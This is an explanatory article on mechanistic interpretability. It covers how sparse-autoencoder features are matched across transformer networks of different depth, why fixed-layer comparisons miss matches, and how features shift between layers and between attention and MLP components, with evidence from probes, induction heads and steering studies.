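# Comparing features across neural networks of different depth: mismatched layers and components

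## Features, layers and what a fixed-layer comparison measures

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of stages, called layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those numbers represent and how the network computes with them. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, for example that a passage is in Arabic or that a word names a month. Researchers often want to know whether two separately trained networks have learned the same feature, and they usually pick one layer in each network and compare what the two represent there. This works less well when the networks differ in depth, meaning the number of layers, because a feature that one network computes early may appear in the other only much later.

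### The residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, called layers. Each layer has two components. The attention module carries information from one token position to another, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each component adds its output to the existing vector at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

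Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, take this description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) and unroll it into a single equation. With slightly different letters it reads

$$r_L = r_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( a_\ell + m_\ell \right)$$

where $r_0$ is the vector the token starts with, $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention module and the MLP in layer $\ell$, and $r_L$ is the residual stream after layer $L$, once $L$ blocks have run. In some designs the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it, in others both read the same vector, but the sum has the same form either way. The equation leaves out normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each component reads it, most of which researchers can fold into the neighbouring weights.

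Because the stream is a sum, a feature is absent from it until an attention module or MLP adds it, unless the starting vector already contained it. The layer that first adds the feature is its write layer. Every later layer can read the feature until some component adds a vector that cancels it or other vectors added to the stream obscure it.

Researchers use relative depth to describe "early" and "late" in networks with different numbers of layers. Relative depth is the number of layers already run divided by the total. After layer 3, a 6-layer network is at relative depth 0.5 and a 12-layer network is at 0.25.

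### Features as directions, and how to find them

Most comparisons start from the working assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If $\phi$ is that direction, the projection $\phi^\top r$ roughly measures how strongly the feature is present in $r$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the stream makes the network behave as if the feature were stronger. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings; some features need more than one dimension, such as the months of the year, which lie on a circle in several models.

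Networks appear to represent many more features than their activation vectors have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This is possible because few features are active at once and their directions need only be nearly perpendicular. As a result, a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

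A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to undo this packing. It takes an activation vector $x$, from the residual stream or from a single component, and rebuilds it from a few active units out of a large number:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry $f_i(x)$ is the activation of one latent. Row $i$ of $W_e$ is the latent's encoder vector, the direction it reads from, and column $i$ of $W_d$ is its decoder vector, the direction it writes when it rebuilds $x$. The terms $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets. Training minimises

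$$\| x - \hat{x} \|^2 + \lambda \, \| f(x) \|_1$$

so that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ comes close to $x$ while the sum of the latent activations stays small; $\lambda$ sets the balance. The decoder vectors normally have unit length. Without that rule the SAE could shrink its activations, lengthen its decoder vectors to compensate, and lower the penalty without using any fewer latents. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP of 512 neurons, with dictionaries (sets of latents) from 512 up to 131,072.

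A latent can measure a feature inaccurately. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two terms for this reason and cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which identically trained SAEs learned different features.

### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks learn the same features, is the reason to expect matches. *Zoom In*, a 2020 Distill essay on vision networks, gave an early statement of it: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, which they find better supported, from a strong one. Weak universality means that networks arrive at the same algorithms or recurring computational patterns, however they encode them. Strong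 universality adds that their internal representations converge on a common form. Networks of different depth could share a feature in the weak sense and still write it at different layers, along different directions and with different components.

There is decent evidence that different networks share features. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers from different random seeds, fitted an SAE to each, and found each latent's closest match in the other network. The median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for raw neurons. Each network had only one layer, so they could not have compared the wrong layers. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared a transformer with a Mamba model, which processes sequences by a different mechanism, and also found that most SAE features were similar.

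### Why directions do not compare and activations do

Two latents can be compared by the cosine of the angle between their decoder vectors if their SAEs were trained at the same location of the same network. This does not work across independently trained networks, because each has its own basis and the same direction can represent different things in each.

Suppose network B is a copy of network A, except that every component rotates its output by $Q$ before adding it to the residual stream and undoes the rotation before reading from the stream. Normalisation aside, B gives the same output as A on every text. But a feature with direction $d$ in A has direction $Qd$ in B, and the cosine between the two can be anything from −1 to 1, depending on $Q$. Training from a different random start has a similar effect, along with other changes. If the networks differ in width, the cosine is undefined.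 For example, in Pythia, a family of open research models, the residual stream has 512 dimensions in the 70-million-parameter model and 768 in the 160-million-parameter model.

To measure the size of this effect in practice, McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained an SAE on the residual stream of one copy of Pythia-70m and applied it to other copies that had trained independently. From layer 3 onward, the reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation. After McCann fitted one rotation for each pair of copies, the same SAE recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. That figure somewhat overstates the rotation's success, because in McCann's smaller test model an SAE also explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance of random Gaussian vectors with matching mean and covariance. A stricter test is whether each latent responds to the same tokens in both copies. On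 that test, the rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer, to between 0.25 and 0.44. The difference in basis therefore accounts for much of the mismatch, but not all of it.

In theory, no coordinate of the residual stream should carry a fixed meaning that could be used to align two networks. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that some coordinates do stand out in practice, and provisionally attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each dimension. But a coordinate that stands out in one network has no designated counterpart in another.

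What survives a change of basis is the record of when a latent is active. If the SAE on B learns the rotated encoder vector, its latent takes the same value on every token as its counterpart in A. Bricken and colleagues accordingly treat a feature as a function that assigns a value to each piece of data, and compare the functions. Write $f_i(t)$ for the activation of latent $i$ in network A on token $t$, and $g_j(t)$ for latent $j$ in network B. The activation correlation is the Pearson correlation over a shared text:

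$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t \big(f_i(t) - \bar f_i\big)\big(g_j(t) - \bar g_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(f_i(t) - \bar f_i\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \big(g_j(t) - \bar g_j\big)^2}}$$

Bars denote averages. The two networks may differ in basis, in width and in the overall scale of their activations without affecting $C_{ij}$.

The models being compared have to process the same units of text. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compare only models that share a tokenizer, so that token 57 is the same token in both. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoid this restriction by splitting each model's token sequence into windows that decode to identical text and reading the activations at the last token of each window.

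High activation correlation between two latents is evidence that they respond to similar inputs, but weaker evidence that the network uses them in similar ways. Bricken and colleagues found a pair of latents, both active on abbreviations of the journal name PLOS ONE, whose activations correlated at 0.98 while their direct effects on the predicted tokens correlated negatively. The disagreement mostly concerned implausible tokens. When they weighted each latent's effect by the token that actually came next, the two kinds of similarity agreed well, and they concluded that activation correlation is a good proxy, at least for one-layer models.

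### Fixed-layer matching

The standard comparison, fixed-layer matching, looks for a feature's counterpart in one chosen layer of the other network.

1. Choose a layer in network A and a layer in network B, usually with the same number.
2. Train an SAE on the activations at each of the two points, or download existing ones.
3. Run the same text through both networks and record the activation of every latent.
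4. Compute the correlation of every latent in A with every latent in B.
5. Pair the latents, either by giving each latent in A its best partner in B, which lets several latents share one partner, or by finding the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation.
6. Count pairs with a high correlation as shared features and the remaining latents as unmatched, after checking the scores against a chance level from shuffled data.

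In *Linguistic Universals*, Zhou and Salhan (2025) propose a simple fixed-layer comparison but report no results. They plan to use Goldfish, a suite of small models for 350 languages, each trained on a single language with the same architecture and training budget. Because the vocabularies differ, they would compare activations over translated sentences instead of tokens. For each pair of languages and each layer $h$, they would correlate the latents of layer $h$ in one model with those of layer $h$ in the other, find the best one-to-one assignment, and use the mean correlation of the matched pairs as the alignment score. They would not compare layer $h$ with layer $h+1$. One of their questions is at which depth languages align best, but a low score at some layer could mean either that the models represent different things or that one reaches the same representation a layer later. For instance,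 a model whose language breaks into many tokens per word might need an extra layer to assemble a word before it can represent its meaning.

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, a paper on vision models, observes that model diffing, the comparison of two models' internals, has so far mostly used a single layer. Researchers sometimes choose one layer for convenience. Lan and colleagues compared Llama 3-8B-Instruct with Llama 3.1-8B only at layer 25, at a time when the library they used offered just one SAE for Llama 3.

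Comparing equal layer numbers is reasonable for networks of the same depth and design, such as retrained copies or a model and its fine-tuned version, because both have the same number of layers in which to build a feature and the same number left in which to use it. Training doesn't force the feature to appear at the same layer in both networks, but a small shift does little harm because a feature usually stays in the stream for some layers after its write layer. The comparison works as long as both networks hold the feature at the chosen layer. If the networks differ in depth, there may be no layer number at which both hold it.

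### An example with 6 and 12 layers

In an invented example, network S has 6 layers and network D has 12. Layer 2 of S writes a certain feature, which an SAE could read from the residual stream after layers 2, 3 and 4, before it fades. Layer 5 of D writes the same feature, which an SAE could read after layers 5 to 9.

| Compared points | Relative depth in S and D | Feature readable in S | Feature readable in D | Result |
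|---|---|---|---|---|
| S after layer 3, D after layer 3 | 0.50 and 0.25 | yes | no | miss |
| S after layer 5, D after layer 5 | 0.83 and 0.42 | no | yes | miss |
| S after layer 3, D after layer 6 | 0.50 and 0.50 | yes | yes | match |
| S after layer 2, D after layer 4 | 0.33 and 0.33 | yes | no | miss |

A researcher who compares the two networks after layer 3 finds the feature in S but not in D, and may conclude that the deeper network never learned it. After layer 5, the researcher would find it only in D and reach the opposite conclusion. No equal layer number works, because the feature is present from layer 2 to layer 4 in S and from layer 5 to layer 9 in D. Comparing at equal relative depth works halfway through each network, after layer 3 in S and layer 6 in D, but it can also miss the match. The last row of the table shows that S writes the feature at 0.33 of its depth and D at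 0.42, so between those depths only S has it. An all-layer search, which compares each layer with every layer of the other network, would find the 15 of 72 possible layer pairs that show the match.

In real networks, features do not switch on and off at sharp boundaries. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) traced features through an 18-layer model using a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on all the layers at once. Most features peaked at one layer and decayed on both sides, often gradually. The offset between models of different depth does occur, however. When Lan and colleagues compared the 6-layer Pythia-70m with the 12-layer Pythia-160m, the third and fourth layers of the smaller model most resembled the fifth to eighth layers of the larger one. Their score measures how similarly whole sets of paired latents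 are arranged, so it cannot show where any particular feature sits, but comparing the two third layers would clearly have missed the region of greatest similarity.

### Four explanations of a miss

When fixed-layer matching finds no counterpart for a feature, the researcher may have looked at the wrong layer or component, the dictionary may have failed to learn the feature, or the other network may lack it.

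S and D illustrate a comparison at the wrong layer. A comparison can also involve the wrong component if the SAEs read the output of a single attention module or MLP instead of the residual stream. If an MLP writes the feature in S and attention writes it in D, two SAEs on MLP outputs will disagree even at perfectly matched depth. Both problems can occur together. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* studied how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. It found that a few attention heads write the relevant signal within the Qwen family, while in other families the information emerged much earlier and was spread over many components. Someone who looked for similar heads at the same place in another family could easily report that the signal was missing.

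A feature can go unmatched because of the SAE's dictionary, even when the network represents it. The SAE may have no latent for the feature, or it may divide the feature differently. Bricken and colleagues found that a dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mainly for the letters, one mainly for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Suvorikova and colleagues calculate how such splitting affects the similarity score in an idealised case where the narrow latents divide the broad latent's inputs cleanly among them. The similarity between the broad latent and a narrow one (a correlation without subtracting the means) is then the square root of the narrow one's share of the broad latent's squared activation. This gives 0.58 for an even three-way split and 0.5 for an even four-way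 split. A match threshold of 0.6 would reject all of these pairs, although both networks represent the same thing. According to Ognev and colleagues, matching SAEs after training them separately pairs only a minority of latents, and it is hard to say how many of the rest go unmatched because of the dictionaries.

A single fixed-layer comparison cannot show that a feature is truly absent from a model, because that requires ruling out the other explanations for a missing match. At any one pair of layers, Lan and colleagues typically kept about a fifth of their latent pairs, after discarding those that responded to punctuation and the like and those that shared a partner. They say the unmatched parts may be features the models do not share or features the SAEs failed to capture. They also suspect that many features are not confined to one layer, so a latent without a partner at one pair of layers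 may well have one at another.

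## Estimating how far a feature may shift in depth

In the invented example above, network S writes a feature at layer 2 of 6 and network D writes it at layer 5 of 12. The possible distance between two write layers depends on why the feature moved. Some features take a minimum number of layers to compute. A deeper network may spread the same computation over more layers, or it may leave the early layers mostly unchanged and use the additional ones for something new. Neighbouring layers may also compute a feature together, in which case it has no exact write layer.

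### Features that need several layers

If a network builds a feature in $k$ steps, each using the result of the one before, and a layer can carry out only one step, the feature cannot appear before layer $k$, whether the network has 12 layers or 24. A step here is the most that one layer's attention and MLP can do together.

The best-studied case is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. If the current token has occurred before, the head attends to the token that followed it last time. To find that token, the head needs an earlier layer to record at each position which token came just before. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer can do the task without this record only if it is very large. For a layer with $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision, the product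 $hmp$ must grow in proportion to the length $n$ of the text. With two layers, $h$ and $m$ can stay constant while $p$ grows like $\log n$.

The proof treats the task as a problem of sending a message. Alice holds a string of bits, and Bob needs the bit at a position that only he knows. They interleave Alice's bits with Bob's markers to form a text on which an induction head would output the right bit. One layer of attention only takes weighted averages over positions, so Alice could summarise her share of those averages in about $hmp$ bits and Bob could finish the calculation. But Alice's message must be at least as long as her string to guarantee that Bob can recover any bit, so $hmp$ must be at least proportional to the string's length.

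This bound would not prevent a real model from doing the task in one layer. In a layer of Pythia-160m, with 12 heads and 768 dimensions, $hmp$ is about 147,000 at 16-bit precision, far more than the few thousand tokens that such a model can process at once. Training seems to be the tighter limit. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which one-layer transformers had difficulty learning the task but two-layer transformers learned it.

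Only steps that cannot run in parallel matter, and there may be far fewer of them than a person would count. The $k$-hop version of the induction task requires repeating the lookup $k$ times, each time starting where the last one ended. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, show that a number of layers proportional to $\log k$ is enough, because a layer can join chains of hops that earlier layers worked out at different positions. Doubling the number of hops therefore adds only a fixed number of layers. Their proof that fewer layers are not enough depends on an unproved conjecture about parallel computing. For chains of facts that a model has memorised, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that longer chains require more layers, but there appears to be no general proof for that task yet.

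A feature may appear later than the earliest layer at which the network could compute it. The minimum depth $k$ only rules out layers before $k$, and for most features nobody knows $k$.

### What a deeper network does with the extra layers

Suppose a 12-layer network writes a feature at layer 4. A 24-layer network could spread the same steps over twice as many layers, each changing the residual stream less. It would then complete the feature at layer 8, which is the same relative depth of 0.33. In general, this stretching moves a feature from layer $\ell$ of a network with $L_A$ layers to layer $\ell L_B / L_A$ of a network with $L_B$ layers.

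Alternatively, the first 12 layers of the deeper network could do roughly what the shallower network does, and the other 12 could build on the result. The feature would stay at layer 4, now a relative depth of 0.17. Many features in the second half of the deeper network would have no counterpart in the shallower one. Features that directly set the next-token prediction would presumably be an exception, because both networks would have them near the end.

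Extra layers might also largely repeat each other's work. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the prediction error of language models falls in inverse proportion to their depth. The paper tentatively attributes this to many layers doing similar things and averaging out each other's errors. It presents this as more likely than layers composing new steps or dividing one smooth path into smaller pieces. If so, a deep network would build a feature from small contributions by many layers.

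### Features without a single write layer

Lindsey and colleagues explain how several layers can share one step. Write $F_\ell(r)$ for everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the stream when it reads $r$. Two successive layers give

$$r_{\ell+1} = r_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(r_{\ell-1}) + F_{\ell+1}\big(r_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(r_{\ell-1})\big)$$

If the output of layer $\ell$ barely affects the directions that layer $\ell+1$ reads, the last term is close to $F_{\ell+1}(r_{\ell-1})$. The two layers then have practically the same input, so a one-step computation can use some neurons from each. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. They expect it when a network has more layers than the computation has steps, which makes it more likely in deeper networks.

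When several layers write a feature, its write layer depends on the threshold the researcher sets. If layers 7, 8 and 9 of a 24-layer network each add a third of the feature's vector, its strength in the residual stream is one third after layer 7, two thirds after layer 8 and full after layer 9. The write layer is therefore 8 with a threshold of one half and 9 with a threshold of 0.9. An SAE applied only to what one of these layers adds to the residual stream would receive a third of the vector.

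Small networks do learn to divide computations in this way. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes toy models that compute many simple functions with fewer neurons than functions. One has 102 input features and 51 neurons spread over three MLPs. In the two-MLP version, training produced individual functions that used neurons from both MLPs. However, the design of these models made such a split hard to avoid, because neurons were scarce and placed in separate layers.

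The evidence from language models is weaker. Many crosscoder latents build up gradually across layers, which is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that the same pattern could arise if one layer wrote a feature completely and the next amplified it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes features that persist across layers from features that several layers form jointly, and found no published limit on how many jointly formed features a network could store.

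The table shows where a 24-layer network would write a feature that a 12-layer network writes at layer 4.

| Assumption | Position in the 24-layer network | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Only the minimum of $k$ steps applies | layer $k$ or later | at least $k/24$ |
| The network stretches the same steps | layer 8 | 0.33 |
| The network keeps the early steps and adds new work | layer 4 | 0.17 |
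| Neighbouring layers share the step | several layers, such as 7 to 9 | 0.29 to 0.38 |

A first search range for a feature runs from the layer with the same number to the layer at the same relative depth. For a feature at layer $\ell$ of the 12-layer network, this means layers $\ell$ to $2\ell$ of the 24-layer network. The range widens with depth, from layers 2 to 4 for a feature at layer 2 to layers 10 to 20 for a feature at layer 10. Both ends of the range are approximate because of shared steps.

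### Evidence from whole layers

The most direct test of stretching comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They took two models that share a tokenizer, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48, and fitted a linear map from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger one. For layer $m$ of the smaller model A and layer $\ell$ of the larger model B, the error of the map $M_{m\ell}$ is

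$$e_{m\ell} = \frac{\| r^B_\ell - M_{m\ell}\, r^A_m \|}{\| r^B_\ell \|}$$

If the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers, the error should be lowest at equal relative depth, so that layer 14 of 28 best predicts layer 24 of 48. If it instead repeats the smaller model's computation and then adds new steps, layers up to 28 should match best at equal layer numbers, and the last 20 layers should be hard to predict. Csordás and colleagues found the first pattern, a clear diagonal from the first layers of both models to the last, and describe the larger model as more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller.

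This result comes from one pair of models in one family, and it is presented as a heatmap without numerical error values. The error is also computed over the whole activation vector, so the strongest directions dominate it. A minority of features could therefore be far from equal relative depth without noticeably changing the heatmap's diagonal.

In other experiments, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that layers start to behave differently around the middle of the network. Layers in the first half add a good deal to the residual stream, and later tokens depend on what they add, while layers in the second half mostly adjust the current prediction. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured where this change falls in Qwen 2.5 models of different depth. One measure was the cosine between a layer's output and the stream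 it is added to, which is negative where layers mostly erase what is there and positive where they mostly strengthen it. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, the sign changed after 17 of 28 layers in the 1.5B model, 28 of 48 in the 14B model and 44 of 64 in the 32B model, or at relative depths of 0.61, 0.58 and 0.69. If each layer in the deeper models did the same job as the layer with the same number in the 1.5B model, the change would have stayed near layer 17.

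Another measure in the same paper, based on the logit lens, gave a less tidy result. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The layer at which this early prediction came halfway to the final one moved from 0.75 of depth in the 1.5B model to 0.85 in the 14B and 0.95 in the 32B. Hu and colleagues call the trend mild and warn that their measures are somewhat unstable. Still, a researcher who expected the 1.5B model's relative depth to hold in the 32B model would have looked about 13 layers too early.

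It is also unclear whether harder inputs push features deeper within one model. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models used later layers for questions with more hops or for harder mathematics problems. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested a relational task with a controllable chain length and found that models do use more layers to combine information across tokens as the chain grows. Features from late in a long chain may therefore shift more than the average shift measured on ordinary text.

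### Evidence from induction heads

Induction heads let researchers check how far a single function shifts in depth, because researchers can recognise these heads in any transformer without training a dictionary. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) feed the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, they measure how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time.

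*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives the positions of induction heads in models of several depths. In 5- and 6-layer models with MLPs, they form mostly in the second-to-last layer, a relative depth of about 0.8. In 24- and 40-layer models, the majority form before the halfway point, which is layer 12 in the 24-layer model. In that model, they would cluster around layer 20 if relative depth were constant and around layer 5 if absolute depth were constant. Constant relative depth clearly does not fit, and the heads sit somewhere between the two predictions, or possibly at the lower one.

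The order in which functions appear by depth seems more stable than their exact positions. Across 12 models with 6 to 48 layers, Yin and Steinhardt generally found induction heads in early-middle layers and function-vector heads slightly deeper. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task shown by a prompt's examples. Some of them had behaved as induction heads earlier in training, so the function at a given position can change even as a single network trains.

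The way a network became deep also matters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studies a 3-billion-parameter model that its developers grew from four layers by repeatedly duplicating layers and training further. It traces the final model's twelve strongest induction heads back to four heads in the original. Copies of the same head ended up at several depths, so a head in another network could have several good counterparts in such a model, and no single shift would describe them all.

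### Evidence from probes

For features that no recognisable head computes, most of the evidence on depth comes from linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of one layer to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, trained probes at every layer of nine models with 18 to 40 layers, on nine datasets of facts, emotions and reasoning. They recorded the relative depth at which accuracy levels off, which they call the converging point. (Their printed formula picks the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3 per cent. On a flat curve that is simply the final layer, so the reported values presumably follow the description in words.)

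Where accuracy rose substantially with depth, it tended to level off earlier, as a fraction of total depth, in the larger models of a family. On Coinflip, a dataset about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of people may have flipped it, accuracy levelled off later in the larger Qwen models. On IMDb film reviews there was no steady trend. The general pattern could arise if accuracy levels off at the same layer number in every model, since layer 12 is halfway through the 24-layer Qwen-0.5B but only 0.3 of the way through the 40-layer Qwen-14B. It could also arise because the larger models are wider, which gives each layer more capacity. Jin and colleagues did not separate these two explanations.

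Later studies disagree about how far features shift in depth. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) found that probes could distinguish five personality dimensions from about 0.2 of depth onward in every model, and that model size had little effect. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) looked for the layer that best reveals whether a prompt belongs to a test of the model. It found that layer at 0.96 and 0.97 of depth in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B, but at 0.02 (the first of 48 layers) and 0.03 in the 14B and 32B versions. No account of stretching or copying predicts a shift from near the end of the network to near its start.

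Pythia models show how such results can mislead, because their best layers differ in ways that depth alone cannot explain. For probes that detect hallucination, *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a best layer at 0.45 of depth in Pythia-160m, which has 12 layers, and 0.47 in Pythia-1.4b, which has 24. This pair fits stretching almost perfectly. But Pythia-410m also has 24 layers, and its best result came from the embedding, before any layer had run. The paper flags this as a possible extraction error. In Pythia-6.9b, which has 32 layers, the best depth was 0.25.

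One problem is that these studies report the layer with the highest score. If a probe does almost equally well at many layers, small fluctuations determine which layer scores highest. A probe can also succeed at a very early layer by detecting telltale words, before the network has computed the labeled property. The layer where accuracy first rises steeply is usually a better guide to where a network forms a feature, although it can also reflect telltale words.

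### Where a feature is computed, read and changed

Researchers use "the depth of a feature" to mean three different things: the layer that writes the feature (the write layer), the layer where a probe or SAE detects it most accurately (the best layer for reading), and the layer where adding its direction to the residual stream changes the model's output most (the best layer for steering). These layers can be far apart in one network, so comparing the write layer in one model with the best layer for steering in another can show a shift even if the two models are identical.

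A feature often becomes easier to read after its write layer, as later layers amplify it or remove interference. It may also have more than one good reading layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how well activations across the depth of 29 models separate sentences that express a concept from sentences that do not, then divided the depth into regions around each peak in separation. Across 17 concepts, each concept had an average of 2.2 regions per model. Two researchers could therefore each find a genuine peak but report different depths for the same feature.

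Steering works only if later layers can still act on the change. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared reading and steering of emotions in three models that process text, audio and images. Depending on the model, the best layer for reading ranged from 0.29 to 1.00 of depth, while the best layer for steering ranged only from 0.48 to 0.74. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes worked best at the last of 28 layers, where steering towards joy had no more effect than steering in a random direction.

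The reported 26-fold advantage of steering in the middle-to-late layers comes from comparing four of those layers steered together with the last layer alone. Steering all four raised the measured probability of joy by 0.55, compared with 0.15 for layer 18 alone and 0.02 for the last layer. With 30 prompts, the interval around 0.15 just includes zero. The best layers for reading and steering do differ in this model, but probably by much less than the 26-fold figure suggests.

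Two studies of text models found that steering at a single layer can fail even where probes work well. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering Gemma-2-2B at the layer where a trained probe was most accurate had almost no effect. Success depended instead on whether the concept already lined up with the directions the model uses to produce its output. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the change from steering at a layer where probes worked well disappeared within a few layers, but steering over a range of layers carried it through to the output.

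The best steering depth might be more consistent across models than the best reading depth, but few studies have tested enough layers to tell. For personality traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *PERSONA* (2026) tried layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 and found that layer 20, about 70% of the way through the model, was best for eight of ten trait directions. Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors one third of the way through each of their 12 models, and this restored most of the lost accuracy in all but one. They did not report results at other depths, so another depth might work better.

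Matching SAE latents by their activations finds layers where a feature can be read, which may come long after the layers that wrote it in each network. To estimate a shift, a researcher should compare the earliest layer at which the feature is clearly readable in each network, using the same threshold for both. If a feature is first readable at layer 4 of 12, the search in a 24-layer network can begin with layers 4 to 8 and a few on either side. If the feature isn't there, the researcher should search the remaining layers before calling it absent, because results from probes are irregular.

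## Choosing between the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs

A search over the right range of depths can still miss a feature if one network writes it with attention and the other with an MLP. The risk depends on whether the SAEs read the whole residual stream or the output of a single component.

### Why either component can write a feature

Later layers read only the residual stream, which does not record which component added what. If a feature has direction $d$, adding $3d$ through the attention output $a_2$ changes the residual stream in the same way as adding $3d$ through the MLP output $m_2$. Training therefore does not directly favor either component, as long as both can compute the feature.

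Many features need both attention and an MLP to compute them. An MLP works on one position at a time, so it cannot use earlier words until attention has brought information about them to its position. Attention can move that information, but once the attention weights are fixed, it only computes weighted sums.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated the two steps in Llama2-7B for words split into fragments. They first used 6,409 pairs of words with the same last fragment, such as "poor" split into "po" and "or" and "error" split into "err" and "or". Copying the second layer's attention output from one word's run into the other's moved the late representation 53 per cent of the way towards the copied word. In pairs that shared their first fragment instead, copying the attention output moved it 1 per cent of the way, and copying the MLP output moved it 53 per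 cent. Attention passes along a weak signal about the first fragment, and the MLP combines it with the second. An SAE on attention outputs would find that signal, but probably not the whole word.

### Parallel blocks and networks without MLPs

In Llama2-7B, both steps fit into one layer because the MLP runs after attention. Researchers call this a sequential block. In a parallel block, both components read the same input:

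$$\text{sequential: } m_\ell = M_\ell(r_{\ell-1} + a_\ell) \qquad \text{parallel: } m_\ell = M_\ell(r_{\ell-1})$$

Here $M_\ell$ is the function the MLP computes, including normalisation. GPT-2 and LLaMA use sequential blocks, while GPT-J and Pythia use parallel ones. *Pythia* (2023) adopts parallel blocks because they make training more efficient without harming performance.

A parallel network needs at least two layers to fetch information with attention and then process it with an MLP. A chain of dependent steps can pass through 24 components in a 12-layer sequential network but only 12 in a parallel one, so a feature may appear in a later layer in Pythia-160m, which is parallel, than in GPT-2 Small, which is sequential and also has 12 layers. Parallel blocks also have fewer places to record, because the residual stream has no intermediate state between attention and the MLP. *Representation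 of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) counts 29 recording points in the 28-layer GPT-J, about half as many as a sequential model of that depth would have.

Mamba has no separate MLP. In the version that Wang and colleagues studied, each layer adds $W_o(s \circ g)$ to the residual stream, where $s$ carries information from earlier tokens, $g$ depends only on the current position, and $\circ$ multiplies the two entry by entry. Because of this multiplication, the layer's output can't be split into an attention part and an MLP part. Wang and colleagues therefore matched Mamba with Pythia through residual-stream SAEs, since individual neurons in the two models hardly correspond. They also found that Mamba often stores information about a token in its internal memory one position late. Someone who recorded that memory instead of the residual stream could miss a match just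 because the token positions differ.

### Factual recall in 17 models

The broadest comparison of attention and MLPs across model families concerns facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models with 12 to 48 layers from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models are Qwen or LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further to imitate its R1 model. For each model, they took 100 factual statements that it completed correctly, of the kind "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They intervened at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Merkel", in three ways:

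1. **Restoration.** They added noise to the subject's embeddings, put one component's original output back, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
2. **Severing.** They restored the original state but held either attention or the MLP at its noisy value, and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared.
3. **Knockout.** Without adding noise, they set the output of attention or the MLP to zero in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's 50 likeliest next tokens still resembled words from Wikipedia passages about the subject.

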